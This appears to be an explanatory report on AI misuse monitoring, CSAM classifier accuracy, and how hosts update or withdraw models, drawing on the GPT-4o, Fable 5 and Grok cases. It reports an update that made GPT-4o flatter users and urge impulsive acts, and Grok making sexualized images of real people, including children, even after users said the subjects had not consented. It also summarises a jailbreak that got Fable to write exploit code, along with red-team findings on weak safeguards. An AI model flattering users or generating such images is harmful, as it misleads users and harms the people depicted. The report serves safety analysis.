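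The law makes it hard to build classifiers for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and to test safeguards against it. Possessing the material needed to train a classifier is illegal for almost everyone, so OpenAI had to work with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which gave it controlled access to data from past cases. OpenAI also points out that American law forbids companies to test a generator by trying to make it produce CSAM, even simulated CSAM. Companies therefore have to test these safeguards indirectly, although they can directly measure how often their safeguards against violent or hateful content fail.

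### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier with low error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it flags something. Suppose people generate 10 million images a day on a service, and 100 of them are illegal. If the classifier catches 95% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones, it will flag 95 illegal images and about 10,000 lawful ones each day. Only about 0.94% of the flagged images are illegal.

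The share of alarms that are right is the detector's precision:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all images that are illegal (the base rate), r is the share of illegal images that the detector catches (the recall), and f is the share of lawful images that it wrongly flags. The table changes one thing at a time, except in the last row, which tests the original detector on 10,000 images, half of them illegal.

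| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Detector catches every illegal image | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Wrong flags fall to 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Wrong flags fall to 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Ten times as many illegal images | 950 | 10,000 | 8.7% |
| Test set, half of it illegal | 4,750 | 5 | 99.9% |

Precision depends mostly on how rarely the detector flags lawful images by mistake, and catching more of the illegal ones hardly improves it. The last row shows how a vendor could truthfully advertise 99.9% precision for a detector even though 99% of its alarms in use are false.

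The alarms are still useful, because a flagged image is about 940 times as likely to be illegal as one picked at random. But somebody has to look at the flagged images. At one minute each, reviewing a day's alarms would take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, and would find 95 illegal images. If the host instead banned users automatically, and every alarm concerned a different account, it would ban about 105 innocent customers for each guilty one.

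A second automatic check can reduce the load. If it also catches 95% of illegal images and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones it receives, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag family beach photographs, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms.

### OpenAI's classifier and its critics

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a CSAM image classifier, free to organizations it approves. OpenAI (2026) published a model card with it, which describes how developers built and tested the model and where it performs poorly. ROOST, which makes free safety software, describes the card as the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST was a partner in the launch, so its praise isn't independent, but it had been calling for such cards before OpenAI produced one.

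The card covers offline tests on images kept out of training and an evaluation in live use, and it has a separate section on live precision. According to ROOST, the card warns that precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on a test set. The base rate is one reason, as the last row of the table shows.

OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America adds that the classifier's flags were about twice as likely to be right. This follows from OpenAI's estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags gives 1.9 times the precision. The gain is only relative, so precision could have risen from 1% to 2%, leaving reviewers with mostly false alarms, or from 40% to 77%.

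A comparison like this can also show that two tools find about the same amount of abuse without showing how much they both miss. Measuring that would require people to check images that neither tool flagged. At the base rate in the example, a random sample of 100,000 images would contain one illegal image on average, and reviewers would have to look through many strangers' private pictures to find it.

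Three companies tested the classifier before its release, but their results measure different things. At fal, which runs image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision for those flags only. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, which measures recall for one kind of material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That figure also depends on the company's rules, since a reviewer may confirm a violation but choose a lesser penalty.

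The most troubling result is that detection varied by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the model card. It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black and between 10% and 16% of the others. If the test images resemble real cases, the classifier is at least twice as likely to miss abuse of Black children as abuse of children in the other groups.

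Rodriguez and colleagues still regard publication as progress, because other developers of CSAM classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products do better. They expect OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They also caution that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's national database of abuse images, probably perform differently. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which might explain some of their favorable view but hardly explains why they drew attention to the card's worst number.

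A service could miss fewer unlawful images of Black children by lowering the score at which it flags images, but it would then flag more lawful images too. Better training data would avoid that trade-off, although OpenAI depends on other organizations for the data.

ROOST also notes the card's disclosure that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. The lack of video testing is serious because the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-made abuse videos rose steeply in 2025. The card also calls for shared, independent tests of detection systems, and ROOST has started researching how accurate existing tools are.

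### Stopping an act, finding the person and deterring others

OpenAI's tests of its image generator offer some evidence on how well monitoring stops individual acts of misuse. The company ran the whole system on a fixed set of prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An unsafe image reached the user for 1.09% of the prompts with one of the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, 1.41% with the other, and 1.64% with the previous version. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. On prompts for sexual content, the system with the first model blocked 89.1%, let an unsafe image through for 0.52%, and returned a safe image for the rest. OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so the rates do not describe ordinary traffic. An automatic grader scored the results and may have made mistakes.

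A failure rate of half a percent is low for one attempt, but a determined user can make hundreds. In the test on sexual content, the checks blocked about 171 prompts for every unsafe image shown. If one person had sent all those prompts, though, the host would probably have had a long record of blocked requests before the first success. An abuser who has found a reliable way around the checks would leave far fewer blocked requests.

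Monitoring can identify a person misusing a model even if it often fails to stop individual acts. If a detector has a 10% chance of flagging each attempt, independently of the others, it has an 88% chance of flagging at least one of 20. The host can then search its logs for that person's other attempts.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. An innocent user who uploads 1,000 pictures to a service that wrongly flags 0.1% of them has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.4% chance of five or more. Waiting for repeated flags therefore protects most innocent users, but it gives less protection to someone whose pictures all share a confusing feature. It also gives a real offender more time. A host can shorten the wait by having a person review each flag, as the video company Runway does, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

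Monitoring deters misuse only if users know about it, but the more they know about how it works, the more easily they can avoid detection. A warning shows users that they are being monitored, which may deter someone who is acting on impulse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the company's new measures as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. But a warning also alerts practised offenders, who may leave before the host has gathered enough evidence for a useful report.

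OpenAI designed the ChatGPT warnings with advice from child-protection groups and from researchers who have evaluated deterrent messages, including Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania. OpenAI could test whether the warnings work by counting later attempts at misuse among similar users who did and did not receive one. Even a large fall in attempts would not prove that the warned users had given up, because some offenders use downloadable models instead of hosted services.

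Companies' published totals are weak evidence for all three effects. Runway made 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. A rise in that number next year could mean more abuse, more customers or a better classifier. In its child-safety report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that one report may cover many images. Totals of banned accounts have a similar flaw, since one person can open several accounts.

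Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. According to ROOST, a few companies make the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. A company that reports nothing may have no abuse on its service, or it may not be looking. ROOST expects reports to rise as more organizations get good tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. Totals would be more informative if companies also published how many requests they handled, what share of flags reviewers confirmed and how many bans they reversed on appeal.

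### Objections to monitoring

The privacy objection is that monitoring treats every user as a suspect. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a system that reads all of it to find a few criminals is a form of mass surveillance. A company that has built such a system to detect CSAM can later use it to look for other content, or a government can order it to. OpenAI's main answer is that humans see very little of what users write. They review it only after a classifier flags possible abuse, and only trained experts on the responsible teams have access to the information.

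That answer is strongest for hash matching, which looks for specific images and reveals little about anything else. It is weaker for classifiers that interpret conversations, because these have to process everything and their mistakes expose innocent people's messages to a reviewer. The answer also depends on the company's restraint, which users cannot check. The case for monitoring for CSAM does not automatically extend to cybersecurity, where a monitor has to examine more of a user's work to tell attackers from defenders.

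Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may insist that a host keep no record of their requests. The host can still run its input and output checks, because these need the data for only a moment. But it has no log to search afterwards, so it may miss a pattern spread over several weeks. The host could keep only the flagged requests, but it would then have no evidence of misuse that the checks failed to flag. It could also leave long-term monitoring to the customer, who already holds the records. This may work when a hospital is watching its staff, but not when the customer is the one misusing the model. For its most dangerous models, the host could refuse to serve customers who won't allow records.

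Wrongful reports are a more concrete harm. A parent who uploads a picture of a child's rash for medical advice could lose their account or face a police inquiry because a classifier misread the picture. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation, so one company's mistake could count against a user at other companies unless those companies check the evidence themselves.

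The main protections for innocent users are human review before any serious penalty and a way to appeal. Small companies have often lacked both. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides review queues, records of decisions and appeals. OpenAI requires organizations that use its classifier to have a way to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC. Repeated exposure to abuse images can damage reviewers' mental health. A better classifier, with fewer false alarms, puts fewer innocent users at risk and leaves reviewers more time for real cases.

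Misuse is hardest to detect when each request looks innocent on its own. A fraudster might ask for a business letter on Monday, a translation on Tuesday and an invoice template on Wednesday, and a check on any one of these requests would have no good reason to stop it. The host has to examine the account's activity as a whole. OpenAI does this for biological misuse of its image generator by combining flags from the image monitor with automated analysis of conversations and human review, and it suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

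Someone who divides the work among several accounts or companies can still escape this kind of review. Even a complete record may be ambiguous, because an honest bookkeeper might make the same three requests as the fraudster. Vetting can help because an approved customer has told the host what the model is for, and the reviewer can compare that purpose with what the customer has done.

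## How updating and withdrawing a model limits harm

Monitoring reduces harm only if the host acts on what it finds. Banning an account stops misuse only from that account. If the model or its safeguards have a flaw, anyone who learns of the flaw can exploit it, so the host has to update the model for everyone or withdraw it.

### Five kinds of correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of action a developer can take when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The right-hand column of the table shows which source of safety each one relies on.

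| Correction | Examples | What the developer is doing |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain users, or keep only an approved list | Restricting access late |
| Access frequency limits | Cap requests per hour, or the number of apps built on the model | Restricting access late |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, switch off fine-tuning, train a dangerous ability out | Mostly updating |
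| Use case restrictions | Forbid high-stakes uses, stop the model from operating other software | Some of each |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, or destroy it | Withdrawing |

O'Brien and colleagues put all five under the heading "Access Restriction", which is too broad because an output filter changes what every user receives without excluding anyone. Limiting a released model to an approved list of users withdraws it from the people who lose access and restricts access for those who have yet to sign up. This step depends on both sources of safety, because a developer can narrow access after release only if it still hosts the model and can tell its users apart.

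Developers can combine corrections so that the corrections do less harm to innocent users. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its cap on hourly requests, and users discover that they can now run the model as an agent that works alone for long periods. Some of them use it in a campaign to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other protections.

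O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage process from cybersecurity:

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, decides who may order a shutdown and agrees on backup systems with customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff collect warning signs, separate real incidents from false alarms and pass serious cases upwards.
3. **Execution.** The developer contains the problem, starts work on a lasting repair, alerts the authorities and moves critical customers to their backups.
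4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer tests the repair, decides whether to restore the model and investigates why earlier checks missed the flaw.

Cutting off access to a model is usually much faster than fixing it. A host can close an account or switch off a model in minutes, while retraining may take weeks and can introduce new faults. Neither measure can recall a harmful output that a user has already shared.

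Much depends on who has the authority to act. In another scenario, an automatic limit cuts off most users in the middle of the night. The head of the security team then shuts the model down completely while the chief executive is asleep, which the written plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues compare such arrangements to the cord on Toyota's assembly lines that lets any worker stop production.

For open models, the paper describes these restrictions as "largely unenforceable".

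### Harm before a fix

The harm that a flaw causes before the developer fixes it depends on how often people exploit it and for how long:

harm before a fix = rate × (time to detect + time to fix)

Suppose a flaw produces 100 harmful outputs a day. If the developer takes 10 days to detect it and 4 to fix it, users obtain 1,400 harmful outputs. If the same flaw is in a downloaded model that nobody can fix, and people use it at the same rate for two years, they obtain 73,000, or about 52 times as many.

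In this example, faster detection prevents more harm than faster repair. Cutting the repair from four days to one would prevent 300 harmful outputs, while halving the time to detect the flaw would prevent 500. Acting quickly matters even more if word of the flaw spreads. If the rate starts at 100 harmful outputs a day and doubles every week, the total over 14 days is about 3,030. Stopping the outputs after 7 days would limit the total to about 1,010, preventing two thirds of the harm.

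OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it in April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

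OpenAI detected the problem about two days after the rollout ended and took two more to fix it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so four days was long enough to affect many of them. OpenAI did not estimate how many replies did harm. If the Sunday night change removed half the problem, it reduced total exposure from the equivalent of about four days to a little over three.

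OpenAI could move this fast partly because it had a better version to restore. If a flaw has been in a model since its release, there is no earlier safe version, and the developer has to create a fix.

### How quickly developers repair safeguards

In the cases companies have described, repairs took between one working day and about two and a half weeks. In the summer of 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Aurascape (2025), a security company, reported another flaw in the same product on 4 August 2025. In a press release promoting its own research, Aurascape said OpenAI confirmed the flaw that day and patched it within two weeks.

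Safeguards against biological misuse took longer to strengthen, because each repair led to another round of testing. Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the two teams met roughly once a week. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained classifiers. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a general way around them took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

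These cases are favourable because the people who found the flaws were trying to help and reported them directly, so the time to detect was close to zero once they had succeeded. A criminal who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret, so the host must notice the misuse itself, and nobody has published good figures for how long that takes. To improve its chances of noticing misuse, Anthropic began requiring customers of its Fable model to let it keep their data for 30 days, a change that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes as having real drawbacks with customers.

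Hosts also have to decide which flaws to fix first. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common way to score jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria: how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. The first criterion is a form of marginal risk, and it matters most for deciding whether a fix will prevent harm.

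### What the option to act is worth

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights doesn't know which flaws people will find later. Keeping control is like buying insurance against the serious ones. Let p be the probability of a serious flaw, L the loss if nobody ever fixes it, and f the share of that loss that occurs before a fix. Without control the expected loss is p·L. With control it is p·L·f. The difference is the value of control:

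value of control = p·L·(1 − f)

In the earlier example, L is 73,000 harmful outputs and f is 1,400/73,000, or about 1.9%. If the chance of such a flaw is 20%, control prevents an expected 14,320 harmful outputs. The table shows how quickly that value falls under less favourable assumptions.

| Situation | Chance of a flaw | Harm prevented if it appears | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 71,600 | 14,320 |
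| Few new flaws expected | 1% | 71,600 | 716 |
| 90% of abusers would switch to an equivalent | 20% | 7,160 | 1,432 |
| Owner waits 600 days before acting | 20% | 13,000 | 2,600 |

Being able to update or withdraw a model has almost no value if serious new flaws are unlikely, if equivalent models are freely available, or if the owner won't act. New flaws may be unlikely in a small, old model that researchers have studied for years, but a developer should be slow to assume this about a new and capable one. O'Brien and colleagues argue that tests before release cannot cover every use, and that some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems. People also keep finding ways to make released models more capable, for example by connecting them to other software, so a model that was safe when its developer tested it may not be safe two years later.

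Even when abusers have access to equivalent models, a fix stops the developer's model from contributing to the abuse. That may matter morally, as well as for the developer's reputation and legal position.

Control also lets a developer start with strict safeguards and relax them later. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It loosened the biology filters in August 2026, and in its tests the system diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A developer that publishes weights with overcautious safeguards can also publish a more relaxed version later, but it cannot tighten safeguards that prove too loose.

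### The removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two strongest models, on 9 June 2026 and withdrew both three days later. On 12 June, the US government sent it an export control directive requiring it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

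CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered Anthropic to remove the models for everyone. Anthropic says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order covered foreign nationals in the US, such as a French engineer in Chicago, and those using the models through other companies' software. Anthropic could be sure of excluding every foreign national only by excluding all customers.

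Anthropic is the only source for its reasons, but they fit the terms of the order. If Anthropic had already known its users' nationalities, it could have kept the service running for Americans. But collecting that information would have meant requiring identity documents from every user, including those who only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. In a letter of 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that exports, including "deemed" exports (access by foreigners inside the country), no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick also confirmed the change publicly (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5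 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

The episode is convincing evidence of the control a company has over a model it hosts. Within hours, one company could remove a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

How much harm the removal prevented is far less certain. The jailbreak Amazon had reported got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, anyone who wanted this particular help could have got it from another model, and removing Fable prevented very little harm.

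Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check it. The government may also have worried that a jailbreak broader than the reported flaw could give the public the hacking abilities of Mythos, which no other released model matched. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, which makes that reasoning hard to assess.

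While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The repair took at most 18 days from the order, but the withdrawal had already stopped any misuse of the model. That is the best argument for being able to withdraw a model with a severe flaw. If the flaw was minor, Anthropic could have repaired Fable while people went on using it.

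### The costs of control

The formula for the value of control leaves out needless withdrawals. If a needless withdrawal has probability q and would cause a loss of C, the developer should subtract q·C from that value. The loss grows as more people come to rely on the model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many people to build on it, and worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw models that customers depend on.

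Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, but customers can now come to depend on a model much faster than before. Greenberg Traurig says some companies' software adopts the newest model automatically. Those companies had to find every tool that used Fable and decide what would do its work instead. Switching to another model could require new checks on data handling, promises to clients and industry rules. Where a hospital or power company relies on a model, suddenly removing it could itself put lives at risk, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on backups in advance. They also warn that a developer might restore a dangerous model too early to meet a contract's minimum level of service, and they recommend exceptions for emergencies.

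Updates can also make a model worse, as one update to GPT-4o did. It had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said that this was the wrong decision. Because OpenAI could update the model for all users at once, the mistake reached all of them at the same time. Someone running a downloaded model would have kept the old version until they chose to change it. OpenAI now intends to let problems of personality and behaviour block a release, as safety problems already could, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

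An update can disrupt research even when it improves the model. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance and admits that its release notes said too little about the changes. A psychologist who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 23 April and repeated the experiment on 26 April would have been studying two different models under one name. Developers could help by publishing a dated record of every change and keeping old versions available to approved researchers, although they could hardly offer an old version to everyone if they had withdrawn it as dangerous.

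The option to act is less valuable when commercial pressure may keep an owner from using it. Withdrawing a model reduces a company's revenue and damages its reputation, may expose it to lawsuits and can send customers to competitors. An owner may wait for a public outcry, as xAI did before limiting Grok's image tools in January 2026. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers, industry standards and legal penalties for companies that don't follow their own plans. Automatic triggers work best when the danger is easy to define, and work badly for something like excessive flattery, which OpenAI wasn't measuring before the release.

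Developers can also use this power against users. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic deliberately weakened its answers to some people working on advanced AI development without telling them (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologized and promised on 11 June to make the restriction visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Hidden changes are worse than open refusals because the user has no reason to look for a better tool. A scientist might abandon a sound idea because a model had been made to give poor advice about it.

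A state can also use the developer's control, as the US government did one day after that apology. The Stimson Center notes that the government's recent shift towards controlling AI models followed a public clash with Anthropic over military use of its models. It warns that governments can use safety measures to discipline companies they regard as disobedient. The June order gave no detailed reasons, so it is hard to rule out that it was a punishment, though the warning doesn't show that it was. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases and asks for a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Such a process would need an emergency route, because waiting for a hearing would delay a fix.

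### Why a licence cannot replace control over a copy

The developers of Stable Diffusion tried to keep some control over the model through its first licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (Rombach, Esser and contributors, 2022), which on paper gave them the power to update it and part of the power to withdraw it. Paragraph 7 reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. It also requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model."

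In practice, the clause gave the developers no way to do either. They had no list of everyone who held a copy, and the weights were ordinary files that could run on a computer with no connection to them. The right to update the model remotely was useless because they had no channel for sending updates. They could sue anyone who refused to use the latest version, but first they would have to find that person and learn which version was running on a private machine. Even then, a court would have to decide what efforts were "reasonable".

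Other parts of the licence weaken the clause further. It grants users who keep to its terms a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence, so the developers could not cancel those users' permission over a flaw discovered later. It also lets people distribute modified versions under different terms. Those terms must repeat the restrictions on harmful use, but the licence does not list the duty to update as one they must repeat.

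The successor licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), appeared three months later. It dropped the right to update the model and the duty to use the latest version, but kept the right to restrict use that breaks the licence. According to SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*, the first licence covers Stable Diffusion 1.x, and the successor covers 2.x and XL.

A contract can still influence a company that can be found and has something to lose. A business that offers Stable Diffusion to paying customers might install a safer version to avoid a dispute. But both licences already forbid using the model to exploit or harm minors, and a person willing to commit a serious crime with it is unlikely to worry about breaching a clause on updates.

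## Child sexual abuse material on hosted services

The first Stable Diffusion licence gave the model's developers a right to update copies they had no way to change. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran its chatbot Grok on its own systems, so it could change the service directly. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make millions of sexualized images, including some of children, xAI first restricted access and then updated the service.

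### The surge on X

Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owned. A user could ask the account to alter a photograph somebody else had posted, and Grok would publish the result in reply, often where the person in the photograph would see it. Most image generators instead give the picture to the user, who then decides whether to spread it.

Some users were already undressing women this way in May 2025, and the practice had become a craze by late December. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that. It posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

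Outsiders estimated how many of these images were sexual, using different samples and definitions. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), analysed everything the account posted over 24 hours in early January. Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, or 85% of Grok's output in the sample, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That implies about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, but the total of 4.4 million works out at about 20,000 an hour. Either Oh picked a quiet day or the data missed many posts, so 6,700 is probably too low for the surge as a whole.

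Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* examined 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model identified the images containing women, another classified those as sexual or not, and the journalists checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced the most widely quoted estimate of images of children. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts: 12,995 were sexualized, and 101 of the sample were sexualized images that probably showed children. CCDH then scaled these up to all 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made:

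101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The equivalent figure for all sexualized images is about 3 million. The sample contained only 101 cases, so sampling error alone means the true number of images of children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definition of a sexual image matters more than the sampling error. It counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This includes pictures of adults who had agreed to them, and probably some pictures of children that a court would not treat as CSAM. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images as CSAM, which CCDH's method does not support.

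*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, reports that 2% of more than 20,000 images showed somebody who appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model. Applied to 4.4 million images, that would be 88,000. This figure doesn't measure sexualized images of children, because it includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and children in ordinary clothes.

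None of these studies establishes how many images were criminal. Irish police have a narrower count of suspected cases. By early March, they had 244 investigations into Grok images, about half of them concerning CSAM.

### The paywall and the block

| Date | Change | Source of safety | Main route left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can make or edit images by asking Grok's account on X | Access restriction | Subscribing, or using the separate Grok app |
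| 14 January | Grok's account stops editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Update | The Grok app and website |
| 14 January | Grok on X stops generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal | Partly both | Using Grok from another country, or through the app |

The paywall excluded most users and gave xAI payment details for the rest, which in principle made misuse easier to trace. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, doubted it would help much, because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. He also objected that tracing begins only after someone has made the image. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts producing fake images of her were already verified subscribers. Both spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit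 Grok’s AI image generation*. The British prime minister's spokesperson complained that xAI had turned making unlawful images into "a premium service".

The number of images nevertheless fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. A subscription cost about $8 a month, and many of the people making these images were evidently unwilling to pay that or to attach a payment card to the request. But some may have moved to the standalone Grok app, which still generated pictures without a subscription, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on the day of the change. xAI did not put the image tools in its app and on its website fully behind a subscription until March.

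The block announced on 14 January was an update, because it changed what Grok would do for everyone, including subscribers. The country limits were part update and part access restriction, because they changed what the service would produce, but only for users in certain places. In the Deutsche Welle article *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, Kapoor (2026) quotes X's statement that the limits apply where such images are illegal. They protect victims poorly because they depend on the user's location, not the victim's. Someone in a country without such a law could still make a picture of a woman in London and post it where her colleagues would see it.

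The block mostly worked where it applied. Conger and colleagues found a week later that Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the app still produced images undressing real people.

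A Reuters investigation found that Grok still generated sexualized images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This failure is more basic than the many that a host can blame on the difficulty of guessing what a user intends, because these users had told Grok that the people in the pictures objected.

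### The power to act and the will to act

xAI could have taken any of the January steps in December. It hardly needed monitoring to discover the problem, because Grok was posting the images in public and victims were reporting them. By CCDH's estimate, each day of the surge added about 2,100 sexualized images of children, so most of the harm came from the time xAI took to decide.

A filter that distinguishes an abusive edit from a swimwear advertisement takes time to build, but xAI could have switched off photo editing in the meantime. This would have annoyed some legitimate users for a few days. The company also had a commercial reason to wait. On 6 January X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that the network had just had its highest engagement ever.

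Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance with European law, found signs that the company had paid little attention to the risk beforehand. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. X had published three annual reports under the Act without mentioning Grok, and in one it classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents, reported by the *Washington Post*, that describe a Grok safety team of two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

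A team that small could not have reviewed many flagged images, so the staff shortage limited what xAI could do as well as reflecting its priorities. But switching off a feature takes very few people. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed safeguards or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. The delay is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't show which motive mattered most.

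xAI acted under heavy pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California announced one on the day of the update. The national blocks were a crude, external form of access restriction, which the governments used to obtain an update. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia followed on 1 February.

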